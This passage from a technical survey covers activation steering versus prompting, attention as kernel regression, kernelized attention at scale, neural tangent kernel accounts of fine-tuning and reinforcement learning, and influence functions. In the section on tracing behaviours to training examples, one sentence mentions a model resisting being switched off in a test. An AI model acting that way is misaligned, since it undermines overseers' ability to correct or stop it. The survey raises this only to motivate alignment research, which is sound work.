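They tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on targets involving language, personality and sentiment. A language model graded the responses from 0 to 4 on whether they met the target, followed the user's instruction and read fluently, and a combined score penalized weakness in any of the three. Averaged over the three models and the three kinds of target, the combined scores are:

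| Method | Broad | Intermediate | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Difference of means | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Trained steering vector | 2.9 | 2.7 | 1.3 |

The difference of means, the method Bigelow and colleagues used, nearly matches a plain prompt on broad targets but does not work on narrow ones. Token-specific effects may partly explain this. A vector that acts equally on every token would have to raise the probability of "hooray" to about 1% everywhere to make it appear about once in 100 tokens, so the word would turn up in random places. A prompt can raise the probability sharply where the word fits without changing it elsewhere.

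Xu and colleagues found that stronger steering tends to improve the target score at first, but beyond some point the responses become less fluent and follow instructions less well. By contrast, the first few added demonstrations often bring most of the improvement for broad and intermediate targets, but they help less for narrow targets and can even do harm.

Steering can handle some precise tasks if the vector comes from the right part of the network. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of turning demonstrations into vectors for Llama-2-Chat 7B. Function vectors, which come from the few attention heads that matter most for a task, were better for tasks with a definite answer, such as naming a country's capital. In-context vectors, which come from overall differences in activations, were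 better for changing the tone of a text. Function vectors did worse than no steering when the task was to continue a negative sentence positively. Brumley and colleagues conclude that neither kind can replace in-context learning in general.

### Results across model families

Most of these studies use a handful of models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried to reproduce steering results on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. On 11 tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation, they asked how often a vector could replace five demonstrations. They tested function vectors and task vectors, which replace the activations at one layer with those from a prompt containing demonstrations. For each threshold, the table gives the percentage of combinations of model and task that reached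 it:

| Method | At least half of five-demonstration accuracy | At least 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 20% |
| Function vectors, best settings found | 76% | 52% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Some models didn't respond at any layer, and the best layer varied widely between models and tasks. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters that Da Silva and colleagues tested, so size may help. They compared the models' architectures but found no pattern that explained the failures.

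These failure rates suggest that phi-4-mini is not an isolated exception. They don't apply directly to the setting Bigelow and colleagues studied, because both steering methods differ from theirs and the tasks are more precise than adopting a persona. Fitting the formula to a new model shows how steering and demonstrations combine in that model, but the theory can't predict beforehand whether the model will have a usable steering direction.

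## Attention as kernel regression

Most exact results about gradient descent assume linear attention, which real language models rarely use. Kernel regression is a closer match for softmax attention, because both predict by taking a weighted average. The match is exact if all keys have the same length. In real models, key lengths vary, and there are several other differences. Broadening the definition of a kernel can cover these differences, but each extension makes the claim that attention is kernel regression harder to disprove.

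### The Nadaraya–Watson estimator

The standard form of kernel regression is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, published in 1964. Given known inputs $k_i$ with answers $v_i$, it predicts the answer at a new input $q$ as

$$\hat{v}(q) = \frac{\sum_i K(k_i - q)\, v_i}{\sum_j K(k_j - q)}$$

The kernel $K$ turns the difference between two inputs into a weight. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K(u) = \exp(-\lVert u \rVert^2 / 2h^2)$. Its bandwidth $h$ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. With a small $h$, the prediction depends mostly on the nearest points, and with a very large $h$, it approaches a plain average.

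Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression*, show how softmax attention follows from this formula. The keys are the known inputs, the values are the answers, and the query is the new input. If keys and queries all have length one, then

$$\lVert k_i - q \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\, q \cdot k_i, \qquad K(k_i - q) = e^{-1/h^2}\, e^{\,q \cdot k_i / h^2}$$

The factor $e^{-1/h^2}$ is the same for every key, so it cancels in the division. This leaves softmax attention with the dot products divided by $h^2$, usually called the temperature.

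Standard transformers divide the dot product of query and key by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. For $d = 128$, this corresponds to a bandwidth of about 3.4. If queries and keys have length one, they are never more than 2 apart, so at this bandwidth the best-matching key gets at most 1.2 times the weight of the worst. A head with unit-length vectors therefore needs additional scaling to be selective.

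This is a rewriting identity, so it holds whether or not anyone has trained the model. The data points are tokens in the prompt. (A different equivalence, for fine-tuning, uses kernels that compare training examples.)

### Keys of different lengths

Without the restriction on length, the exponential of the dot product splits into three factors:

$$e^{\,q \cdot k_i / h^2} = e^{-\lVert k_i - q \rVert^2 / 2h^2} \; e^{\,\lVert k_i \rVert^2 / 2h^2} \; e^{\,\lVert q \rVert^2 / 2h^2}$$

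The first factor is the Gaussian kernel. The last factor is the same for every key and cancels in the division, but the middle one depends on the key's length and does not cancel.

This factor can reverse which key gets more weight. Suppose the query is 1, the keys are 1 and 3, and the temperature is 1. The Gaussian kernel gives the keys weights proportional to $e^0$ and $e^{-2}$, or about 0.88 and 0.12 after normalization. Dot-product attention gives them weights proportional to $e^1$ and $e^3$, or about 0.12 and 0.88. The key that equals the query now gets the smaller weight because the other key is longer.

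A network could correct for this by giving each key a second entry equal to minus half its squared length, and giving the query a second entry of 1. The dot products become $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and $3 - 4.5 = -1.5$, and the weights are 0.88 and 0.12 again. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (Goel and Bartlett, 2023) proves more generally that softmax attention can represent a Gaussian-kernel estimator exactly if the embedding includes the squares and products of the input's entries. This is an existence result, and it gives no reason to think language models learn such features.

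*Local Linear Attention* (Zuo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) treats the correction as unnecessary because the leftover factor, which depends on the key's length, can act as a position encoding. That would work if the length depended mainly on the key's position, but it can also depend on the token.

Most measurements of key lengths in pretrained models come from engineers who want to save memory by discarding keys. According to *KeyDiff* (2025), most keys and queries have similar lengths, so their directions matter more than their lengths.

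Attention may differ from distance-based kernel regression even when keys have fairly similar lengths. If two keys with 128 entries each are equally far from the query, but one has length 10 and the other length 12, the longer key gets seven times the weight under the standard scaling.

However, *A Simple and Effective $L_2$ Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* (2024) found that short keys often receive more attention than long ones. This is compatible with the formula, because a longer key can be far enough from the query to outweigh the advantage of its length. If the query is 1 and the keys are −1 and −3, the shorter key gets 88% of the attention. A Gaussian kernel would give it 99.8%, so length still helps the longer key. Short keys should receive more attention wherever most keys point away from the query.

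### What a broader kernel can absorb

If any positive function of the query and the key counts as a kernel, not just the Gaussian, the length factor becomes part of the kernel and the match is exact again. The equivalence then means only that a head outputs an average of its values with positive weights.

Given demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a new input of 3, kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 1 predicts 3.6. The correct answer is 6, but no kernel can predict more than 4. This limit applies to a single head whose values are the answers. A whole transformer can exceed it, because later matrices can rescale the output and one head can subtract from another.

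Separate matrices for queries and keys are a more serious departure from kernel regression. Under a Gaussian kernel, every point is most similar to itself. In an attention head, if the query matrix is the identity and the key matrix is its negative, the tokens least like the current one get the most weight. An asymmetric kernel can describe this, but it drops the assumption that similar inputs have similar outputs, which is what makes kernel regression useful.

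Kernel regression is easy to extend to position encoding. Some encodings lower a key's score in proportion to its distance from the query in the text. Because the exponential turns sums into products, this multiplies the kernel for content by a second kernel for position. Kernel regression on content alone predicts that the order of its data has no effect, but Shen, Mishra and Khashabi found that prompted LLaMA-7B is very sensitive to order. Adding position to the kernel removes that prediction, so order effects are no longer evidence against the kernel regression account.

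Causal masking stops a token from attending to later ones, so each prediction uses only the data seen so far. In a single layer, the predictions are still those of kernel regression. But a token normally also attends to itself, so the average includes a value at the point where the answer is supposed to be unknown.

With several layers, masking matters more. The model computes the keys and values of the first demonstration without using the second, so their order can affect the answer even without a position encoding. The kernel view also becomes much less informative, because the keys and values in deep layers depend on what earlier layers computed. Suppose that earlier layers solve the example above by gradient descent or the least-squares formula and store the answer, 6, at some position. A later head then puts all its weight on that position and copies the 6. That head is formally doing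 kernel regression with one relevant data point, but this doesn't explain how the model found the answer.

Many heads put most of their weight on an attention sink, an uninformative token that is often the first one in the text. A kernel account can treat the sink as an artificial data point with a value near zero. If the sink takes 90% of the weight, the head's output shrinks to about a tenth of the average of the other tokens' values, so the head has little effect. According to *KeyDiff*, the keys of sinks are often short but point in nearly the same direction as the average query. The kernel formula still holds, but a high weight no longer indicates that a token is relevant.

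### The kernel account in GPT-J

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) carried out the most direct test on a pretrained model in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*. They make assumptions similar to those of Xie and colleagues, including that hidden Markov models generate the text. Under these assumptions, as the number of demonstrations grows, Bayesian predictions approach a kernel regression on the demonstrations, up to an error that may not shrink to zero. The kernel in the theorem is a dot product without an exponential, and they call its correspondence to softmax attention a loose analogy.

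They then tested the analogy on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, using the film-review dataset SST-2. For each attention head, they averaged the demonstrations' labels using the head's attention weights. For some heads in layers 16 to 21, the result matched the model's prediction up to 89.2% of the time and the correct label up to 86.4% of the time.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks. GPT-J's accuracy was 89.6%. On a task with two labels, methods with accuracies of 89.6% and 86.4% agree on about 79% of cases even if their errors are unrelated. They agree on more if both tend to fail on the same difficult reviews. The figures are also the best among several hundred heads.

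It is also unclear whether the attention weights cause the prediction or result from it. By layer 16 the model may already have classified a review as positive, and a head could then attend to the demonstrations labelled "positive" as a result. Averaging the labels with this head's weights would then match the model's prediction even though the head did not cause it. Replacing the attention weights and checking whether the prediction changes would help settle this.

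Han and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why models are sensitive to the order of demonstrations, or why they often still answer well when the demonstrations have random labels. A weighted average of random labels contains no information about the right answer, so a model that answers well anyway must be using something other than that average. Kernel regression therefore describes at most part of what GPT-J does with a prompt.

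### Training sets the bandwidth

The kernel view makes better predictions about small models trained directly on regression. The best bandwidth depends on the problem, because averaging over a wide window cancels noise in the answers but blurs a function that changes quickly. If training teaches a head to do kernel regression, it should learn a narrow window for fast-changing functions and a wide one for noisy answers.

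Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Transformers*, prove that in their setting, minimizing the training loss of a single softmax head amounts to learning the bandwidth of a Nadaraya–Watson estimator. For constant functions the best bandwidth is infinite, so the head averages all the answers equally. The learned bandwidth works for new functions that change about as fast as those in training, but changing only this rate makes the head's predictions worse.

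Linear attention can't adapt in this way, because scaling the dot products doesn't change the ratios between its weights. If two keys have dot products of 0.5 and 1 with the query, linear attention gives the second key twice the weight of the first, and still does if both dot products are ten times larger. Softmax gives the second key 1.6 times the weight of the first, and 148 times after the same scaling.

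These proofs cover one attention head on artificial problems, with the query and key matrices merged into a single matrix. They give a reason to expect adaptive widths in larger models but include no measurements from those models.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, studied classification and described the result as gradient descent. Kernel gradient descent trains a linear model on features $\phi(x)$ whose dot products equal the kernel, $\phi(x) \cdot \phi(x') = K(x, x')$. Starting from zero, one step on the usual classification loss gives the new input $x$ the class scores

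$$\frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, K(x_i, x)$$

where $y_i$ has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. (A further softmax turns the scores into probabilities.) With a plain dot product as the kernel, this is the familiar gradient step that linear attention can carry out. Softmax attention uses a Gaussian kernel, if the inputs have length one, and also divides by the total similarity $\sum_i K(x_i, x)$. Dragutinović and colleagues interpret the division as a step size that adapts to the context. If ten times as much similarity surrounds the new input, the step is a tenth as large.

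One-layer softmax transformers were trained on prompts with 100 demonstrations from five classes. The inputs were points on a sphere in five dimensions. After two constants were fitted, the kernel step closely matched the trained model. On individual prompts, the two gave almost the same probability to the correct class, and their predictions were about equally uncertain.

This is a good trained match, but the name "gradient descent" is debatable. An ordinary gradient step produces one updated model that is used for every new input, whereas here the step size depends on the input. The formula is also a constant times the Nadaraya–Watson estimate of how common each class is near the new input. The experiment can't distinguish between the two descriptions because they make identical predictions.

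In the experiments, a kernel step with a well-chosen width and a fixed step size was about as accurate as the trained model, but its probabilities were less well calibrated and its loss was higher. Adapting the step size helped little when the kernel had the wrong width.

Some of the trained models also learned a different strategy, attending to the demonstrations furthest from the new input and ruling out those classes. Separate query and key matrices allow this reversed similarity, and training produced it here. The general claim that the model uses some kernel is consistent with both strategies but isn't specific enough to predict either.

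### New forms of attention

The kernel view has also helped researchers design alternatives to softmax. A Gaussian kernel gives every key some weight, however distant, so in a long text the small weights on many irrelevant tokens can add up. Statisticians also use compact kernels, which give no weight beyond a certain distance. The Epanechnikov kernel, for example, is proportional to $\max(0,\, 1 - \lVert u \rVert^2 / h^2)$.

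Santos and colleagues show that several existing forms of sparse attention correspond to compact kernels when keys and queries have length one. One of them, sparsemax, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the weights sum to one. For scores of 1, 0.8 and −0.5, the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0, whereas softmax would give 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11. Sparsemax is Epanechnikov regression with a bandwidth that adapts to the scores. A family called entmax connects sparsemax to softmax through smoother compact kernels.

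These kernels were tested in Memory Mosaics, an architecture designed to perform kernel regression explicitly. It uses the same vector as query and key, fixes that vector's length, omits position encoding and excludes a token's own value from the average. An ordinary transformer would need all these changes before the derivation applied to it literally.

The choice of kernel often made little difference. On a test of inferring the rules of artificial languages from 1,000 training examples, Memory Mosaics reached 93.9% accuracy with a Gaussian kernel and 94.2% with sparsemax, while an ordinary transformer reached only 54.5%. The design of Memory Mosaics apparently mattered much more than the kernel's shape. With 40,000 examples, all three models reached about 95%. Compact kernels had a clearer advantage on long sequences. On a recall task with sequences 16 times longer than in training, one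 entmax kernel gave exact answers 89% of the time on average, compared with 68% for a Gaussian restricted to the 32 nearest keys. All these models had fewer than a billion parameters.

Cutting off the kernel also does little harm in a larger pretrained model. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) describes a method that ignores keys whose dot product with the query falls below a threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, keeping about 10% of the keys gave an average score of 41.8 on six long-document tasks, compared with 41.7 with all keys. On retrieval and tracking tasks with 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell from 93.3% to 90.7%.

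Local linear attention addresses a different weakness, which is that a kernel average is biased near the edge of the data, where all the neighbours lie on one side. Text generation may often have this problem, since it always continues past the data seen so far. Statisticians avoid the problem by fitting a weighted line around the new input instead of taking a weighted average. In the running example, the line through (1, 2) and (2, 4) gives the correct answer of 6 at input 3, whatever weights the kernel assigns.

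Zuo and colleagues built an attention mechanism that fits a local line to keys and values. They prove that, if the function changes steeply enough at the edge of the data, the average squared error of the kernel average falls no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$ with $n$ data points in $d$ dimensions. The error of the local line falls at least as fast as $n^{-4/(d+4)}$. For $d = 1$ the exponents are −0.75 and −0.8. For $d = 64$ they are about −0.045 and −0.059, so a thousand times more data would reduce the error by only 27% and 33% at these rates. A head that learns well from a short prompt must therefore exploit simpler structure than the theorem assumes. The new mechanism outperformed strong alternatives in their experiments on artificial tasks, but it requires more computation than softmax.

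Attention has also influenced statistics. In *Supervised learning pays attention*, Craig and Tibshirani (2025) fit a separate regression for every new case, giving more weight to similar training cases. They measure similarity with a random forest, a method that learns which features predict the answer. Blending this method with an ordinary lasso (a regression that sets many coefficients to zero) beat the lasso alone on 11 of 12 datasets. In their view, the learned similarity distinguishes their method from classical kernel regression. Transformers differ from classical kernel regression in the same way. Most of their usefulness comes from learning which inputs count as similar, while the Nadaraya–Watson formula applies only once a similarity measure has been chosen.

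### Replacing softmax at scale

If attention worked simply because it is kernel regression, another reasonable kernel should work about as well. Kernelized attention, which replaces $e^{q \cdot k}$ with $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$ for some fixed list of features $\phi$, provides a test. The model can then keep a running sum of the products of values and key features instead of storing each key, so its memory stays the same size however long the text is.

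The main evidence comes from Shen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*. They trained four architectures at six sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. LLaMA uses softmax attention. TNL and cosFormer2 use kernelized attention, and HGRN2 is a related recurrent network. The retrieval test hides a question and its answer in a long text and then asks the question. The results at 7 billion parameters were as follows (lower perplexity means better prediction of text):

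| Model | Commonsense accuracy | Perplexity, WikiText-2 | Perplexity, LAMBADA | Retrieval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (softmax) | 56.7 | 15.2 | 5.9 | 59.7 |
| TNL | 58.6 | 14.1 | 5.5 | 20.5 |
| cosFormer2 | 57.9 | 13.5 | 6.4 | 23.6 |
| HGRN2 | 58.8 | 13.8 | 5.2 | 30.8 |

The alternatives to softmax attention match or beat it on most language measures but reach at most about half its retrieval score. At 160 million parameters and below, no architecture could do the retrieval task. At 410 million, LLaMA, which uses softmax, scored 52.3 and the best alternative scored 14.2. Softmax stayed well ahead at every larger size. An average over ordinary language tasks would not have shown this difference.

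Shen, Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the fixed memory. In the simplest form of linear attention, a head with 128 entries per key can keep at most 128 keys perfectly separate, because no more than 128 directions can be mutually perpendicular. The models read 8,192 tokens at a time in training, far more than 128. Keys that are not perpendicular interfere with each other. For example, if two keys of length one have a dot product of 0.5 and their values are 10 and 2, looking up the first returns 11 instead of 10. A softmax model has to keep every key, because no finite list of features reproduces the Gaussian kernel exactly, and it can therefore look up any earlier key.

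Duranthon, Marion and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention*, discuss these results and several other studies with the same pattern, and offer a theory. In their task, the answer depends on one token at an unknown position. They prove that softmax attention can reach the lowest possible error and that linear attention can't. Both the exponential and the division by the total contribute to this advantage. The proof assumes that the odds between two positions are exponential in the difference of their scores. Softmax has this form, so its weights equal the posterior probabilities of the positions. The assumption is natural for Gaussian data, but it favours softmax.

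In the comparison at scale, the alternatives differ from LLaMA in their position encodings and gates as well as their kernels. cosFormer2 also replaces the division by the total weight with another normalization, so its output isn't a Nadaraya–Watson average. The results therefore can't show how much of the retrieval gap comes from the kernel's shape. Santos and colleagues changed only the kernel in Memory Mosaics, which still kept every key, and several compact kernels did about as well as the Gaussian. Storing every key may therefore matter more for retrieval than using the exponential kernel. Testing this would require training models with several billion parameters that store every key and differ only in the kernel.

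## Fine-tuning as regression with a fixed kernel

Training can also be described with a kernel, where the data points are training examples instead of tokens in the prompt. If training changes a network's weights very little, the network's output is nearly a linear function of the change, and training amounts to kernel regression with a kernel that depends only on the starting weights. In language models, this approximation works for some short fine-tuning runs and seems to work for much reinforcement learning. It fails badly for the supervised training that turns a base model into a reasoning model.

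### The neural tangent kernel

Let $f(x; w)$ be a network's output on input $x$ with weights $w$, and let $w_0$ be the weights before training. The linear approximation is

$$f(x; w) \approx f(x; w_0) + \nabla f(x; w_0) \cdot (w - w_0)$$

where the gradient $\nabla f$ lists how fast the output changes with each weight. Take a "network" with a single weight and the output $f(w) = w^2$, starting at $w = 1$, where the slope is 2. For a step of 0.01, the approximation gives 1.02 and the true output is 1.0201. For a step of 1, it gives 3 and the true output is 4. The error is the square of the step, so it is negligible for small steps and large for big ones.

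A gradient step on training example $x_i$ moves the weights by $-\eta\, e_i \nabla f(x_i; w_0)$, where $e_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output (for squared error, the prediction minus the answer). The output on another input $x$ therefore changes by

$$-\eta\, e_i\, K(x, x_i), \qquad K(x, x_i) = \nabla f(x; w_0) \cdot \nabla f(x_i; w_0)$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel. It treats two inputs as similar if the same weight changes would affect the outputs on both.

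The equivalence also requires the kernel to stay the same during training. In the example, the kernel is the squared slope, which starts at 4. It is 4.08 after the step of 0.01 and 16 after the step of 1. With a fixed kernel and squared error, training leads to

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + k(x)^{\top} (K + \sigma I)^{-1} (y - f_0)$$

Here $f_0$ denotes the outputs before training, $k(x)$ lists the similarity of $x$ to each training example, $K$ is the matrix of similarities among the training examples, and $y$ contains the answers for those examples. The penalty $\sigma$ decreases with longer training.

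This is a different kind of kernel regression from the Nadaraya–Watson average. The inverse matrix corrects for overlap between examples, and the resulting weights can be negative, so predictions can fall outside the range of the known answers. For the linear model $wx$ with examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the kernel is $x x'$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $w$ starting at zero, the formula predicts 5 at input 3, as ridge regression does, while a weighted average could not exceed 4.

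### Infinitely wide networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the equivalence becomes exact for infinitely wide networks. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with a smooth nonlinearity and weights drawn from a standard Gaussian. Each layer divides its weighted sum by the square root of the number of its inputs, and training takes infinitely small steps. As the layers grow wider, the kernel at the start of training approaches a fixed formula that depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel stays constant during training because so many neurons contribute to the output that each one's activation barely has to change, although the combined effect of these changes is substantial.

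For squared error, Jacot and colleagues also calculate how fast the network learns. The error has one component for each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of the kernel, and that component shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Because the kernel is fixed, these rates are set before training begins, and the network learns components with small eigenvalues very slowly. At $t = 5$, a component with $\lambda = 1$ has fallen to 0.7% of its original size, while one with $\lambda = 0.01$ is still at 95%.

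Attention needs further assumptions because each head computes one weight for each pair of tokens. This table of weights stays the same size however wide the network is, so its randomness does not average out. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *Infinite attention*, showed that under the standard scaling, which divides dot products by $\sqrt{d}$, the number of heads must also go to infinity. They then replaced the softmax with plain dot products, as in linear attention, to get a kernel they could calculate. Dividing by $d$ instead lets them keep the softmax, but every token then gets equal attention unless the query and key matrices start out identical.

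The attention kernel classified 86.1% of 25,000 film reviews correctly, compared with 85.0% for a linear regression on averaged word vectors. The best trained models of the time reached 97.4%.

### The scaling that lets features change

Whether a very wide network has a fixed kernel depends on its scaling, meaning how the size of the initial weights, the multipliers on them and the learning rate change with width. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved for a family of scalings that if training is stable and changes the network's function at all, the infinite-width limit either follows a fixed kernel or changes the network's internal features, but not both. The usual settings lead to a fixed kernel because the learning rate has to be inversely proportional to width to keep training stable. A different scaling, which they call the maximal update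 parametrization, allows a learning rate that doesn't depend on width and changes the features as much as stability permits.

They call this a "fatal weakness" of the kernel theory as a model of practice, because pretraining is useful for the features it produces. In Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors, the vectors for American cities and states separate into two groups in the feature-learning limit but stay essentially random in the kernel limit.

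*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018) shows that almost any model, not just an infinite network, behaves linearly if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant. Suppose training has to raise the output of the model $\alpha(w^2 - 1)$ from 0 to 1, starting at $w = 1$. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight must reach 1.414, where the linear approximation gives 0.83. With $\alpha = 100$, the weight need only reach 1.005, where the approximation gives 0.998.

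A fixed kernel therefore can't explain how a language model acquires its features in pretraining. It is more likely to describe fine-tuning, because the model already has useful features by then.

### Fourteen tasks with RoBERTa

The theorem of Jacot and colleagues assumes random initial weights, so it does not apply to pretrained models. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) extended it to this case in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They assume that a prompt turns the task into one that pretraining already covers, and that an infinitely wide pretrained model would solve it perfectly. Fine-tuning a wide model then requires only small changes and follows a fixed kernel.

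They tested this on RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million parameters that fills in blanks in text. For sentiment, the prompt adds "It was" and a blank to a review, and the model chooses between "great" and "terrible". They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per label and five random training sets for each. The table shows average accuracy in percent with 64 examples per label, for ordinary gradient-based fine-tuning and for regression with the pretrained model's kernel.

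| Task | Fine-tuned | Kernel |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| MR (film reviews) | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| AG News (news topics) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| MNLI (the same, with a "maybe" option) | 68.7 | 60.4 |
| SNLI (the same, with a "maybe" option) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| TREC (type of question) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues considered the kernel able to solve a task if it reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned performance, and 12 of the 14 tasks met this criterion. They also checked the two approximations directly by inserting the fine-tuned weights into the linear formula and comparing the kernel before and after training. Eight tasks consistently passed every check.

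These checks are lenient. The linear model passes if it achieves half of the improvement from fine-tuning, so if fine-tuning raises accuracy from 60% to 90%, the linear model needs only 75%. The kernel counts as fixed if its entries change by less than 200% on average. Malladi and colleagues say they chose the thresholds by hand and urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

The prompt greatly affected how closely the kernel matched fine-tuning. Without a prompt, fine-tuning trains a new output layer for the labels, and the kernel fell up to 16 points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap with a prompt was 3 points. The failures fit this pattern, since the TREC prompt is little more than a colon, and the MNLI and SNLI prompts put "Maybe" between two sentences, which often produces ungrammatical text. Training settings also matter. The kernel solved AG News, but fine-tuning with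 the Adam optimizer did not behave like the kernel, probably because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large for the approximation to hold.

### LoRA

In LoRA, the low-rank change to each weight matrix is a product $BA$ of two narrow matrices. Malladi and colleagues proved that training only $B$ and $A$ leaves the kernel almost unchanged if $B$ starts out random, $A$ starts at zero and their shared inner dimension is large enough. So if full fine-tuning follows a fixed kernel, LoRA follows nearly the same one. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (2024) builds theory on the fixed-kernel assumption, but its language experiments train a linearized version of RoBERTa-base, so they can't show whether ordinary LoRA training is linear.

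*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) measured the gap, again on RoBERTa-base, using the KL divergence between the predictions of a model trained with LoRA and those of its linear counterpart. On SST-2 the divergence was 0.54, which is large. Two models differ by about that much when one gives an answer a probability of 95% and the other gives it 47%.

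They then penalized movement away from the pretrained weights, which their theorems predict should bring the two models closer. The strongest penalty cut the distance moved to about a ninth, but the divergence fell only to 0.32, and accuracy dropped from 91.6% to 89.3%. Milder penalties reduced accuracy little or not at all but left divergences between 0.43 and 0.58. The linear model was trained separately, so part of the gap may come from differences in training rather than from curvature. Even so, these results support a much weaker claim than the one in the paper's title.

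*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the kernels of two larger models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while LoRA trained them to judge the sentiment of financial text. It used cosine similarity, which compares the relative sizes of a kernel's entries and ignores their overall size. If every entry doubled, the similarity would stay at 1, and regression without a penalty would reach the same final predictions sooner. A high similarity would therefore be useful for predicting which examples help each other, but it wouldn't show that the linear formula gives the right outputs.

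### Reinforcement learning

The best evidence for linear behaviour in larger language models comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model on problems such as maths questions by making its correct answers more likely. In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) put the weights of released models into a linear approximation around each one's starting model, then measured the KL divergence between the real and the linear predictions.

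| Trained model | Training | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised | 12.73 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised | 17.95 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement, maths | 0.06 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | Reinforcement, code | 0.125 |
| Polaris-4B | Reinforcement, maths | 0.052 |
| GT-Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement, maths | 0.042 |

If the trained model gives a token a probability of 95% and the linear version gives it 85%, the divergence is about 0.05. A divergence of 12.7 would mean that the linear version gives that token a probability of roughly one in a million, so the approximation is useless for the two supervised models.

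The figures for reinforcement learning may be low partly because training changed the predictions very little. If training shifted a model's predictions by only 0.06, a formula that predicted no change would do just as well. A fairer measure would be the share of the change that the linear formula captures, as in Malladi and colleagues' test. The supervised and reinforcement runs also differ in their data and, in most cases, their starting models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

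Nguyen and colleagues also measured the kernel directly in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, comparing it on 256 examples before and after training. Reinforcement learning hardly changed it, while supervised fine-tuning changed many entries substantially. The fixed-kernel approximation began to break down when they extended reinforcement learning on hard problems from 512 steps to 2,048. Over the same period, the model got worse at easy problems but solved more of the problems that the original model could not.

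*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the log-probabilities of individual tokens change in nearly a straight line during training, with a typical $R^2$ near 0.8. This is linearity in training time rather than in the weights, so it isn't evidence for a fixed kernel. In the earlier example, the output $w^2$ isn't linear in the weight, but it would rise in a straight line over time if the weight followed $w = \sqrt{1+t}$.

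### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

If a model resists being switched off in a test, the cause might be stories about AI in its pretraining data or something that later training rewarded. These causes call for different remedies, so alignment researchers would like to trace behaviours to particular training examples. Influence functions try to do this. They estimate how an output $f$ would change if training gave example $i$ slightly more weight:

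$$I_i = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the example and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Without $H^{-1}$, this is the tangent kernel multiplied by the error on the example, which is the effect of one more gradient step on it. The inverse matrix accounts for how the rest of the training data would push back.

Influence functions also use a local approximation, but around the trained weights instead of the starting ones. Removing one document from millions is also a far smaller change than fine-tuning. So the fixed kernel's failure in supervised training doesn't by itself refute influence functions.

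Influence functions are inexact even in simple cases. Suppose a model has one weight and fits the numbers 2, 4 and 12 by least squares, so the weight is their mean, 6. The influence formula predicts that removing 12 would lower the weight to 4, but the mean of the other two numbers is 3. With thousands of examples this error almost disappears. Neural networks have a more serious problem, because their loss has many low points and retraining may end up at a different one. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), citing Bae and colleagues (2022), explains that influence functions in neural networks approximate the "proximal Bregman response". This is roughly how the trained model would change if the training examples were reweighted and it had to stay close to its present state, which can differ from what retraining without the example would produce.

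### Checks against retraining

The standard check on influence scores is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers retrain a model on each of many random subsets of the training data, and predict each model's result by adding up the influence scores of the examples in its subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reports a typical test, which uses GPT-2 and 100 subsets, each containing half of a small collection of Wikipedia text.

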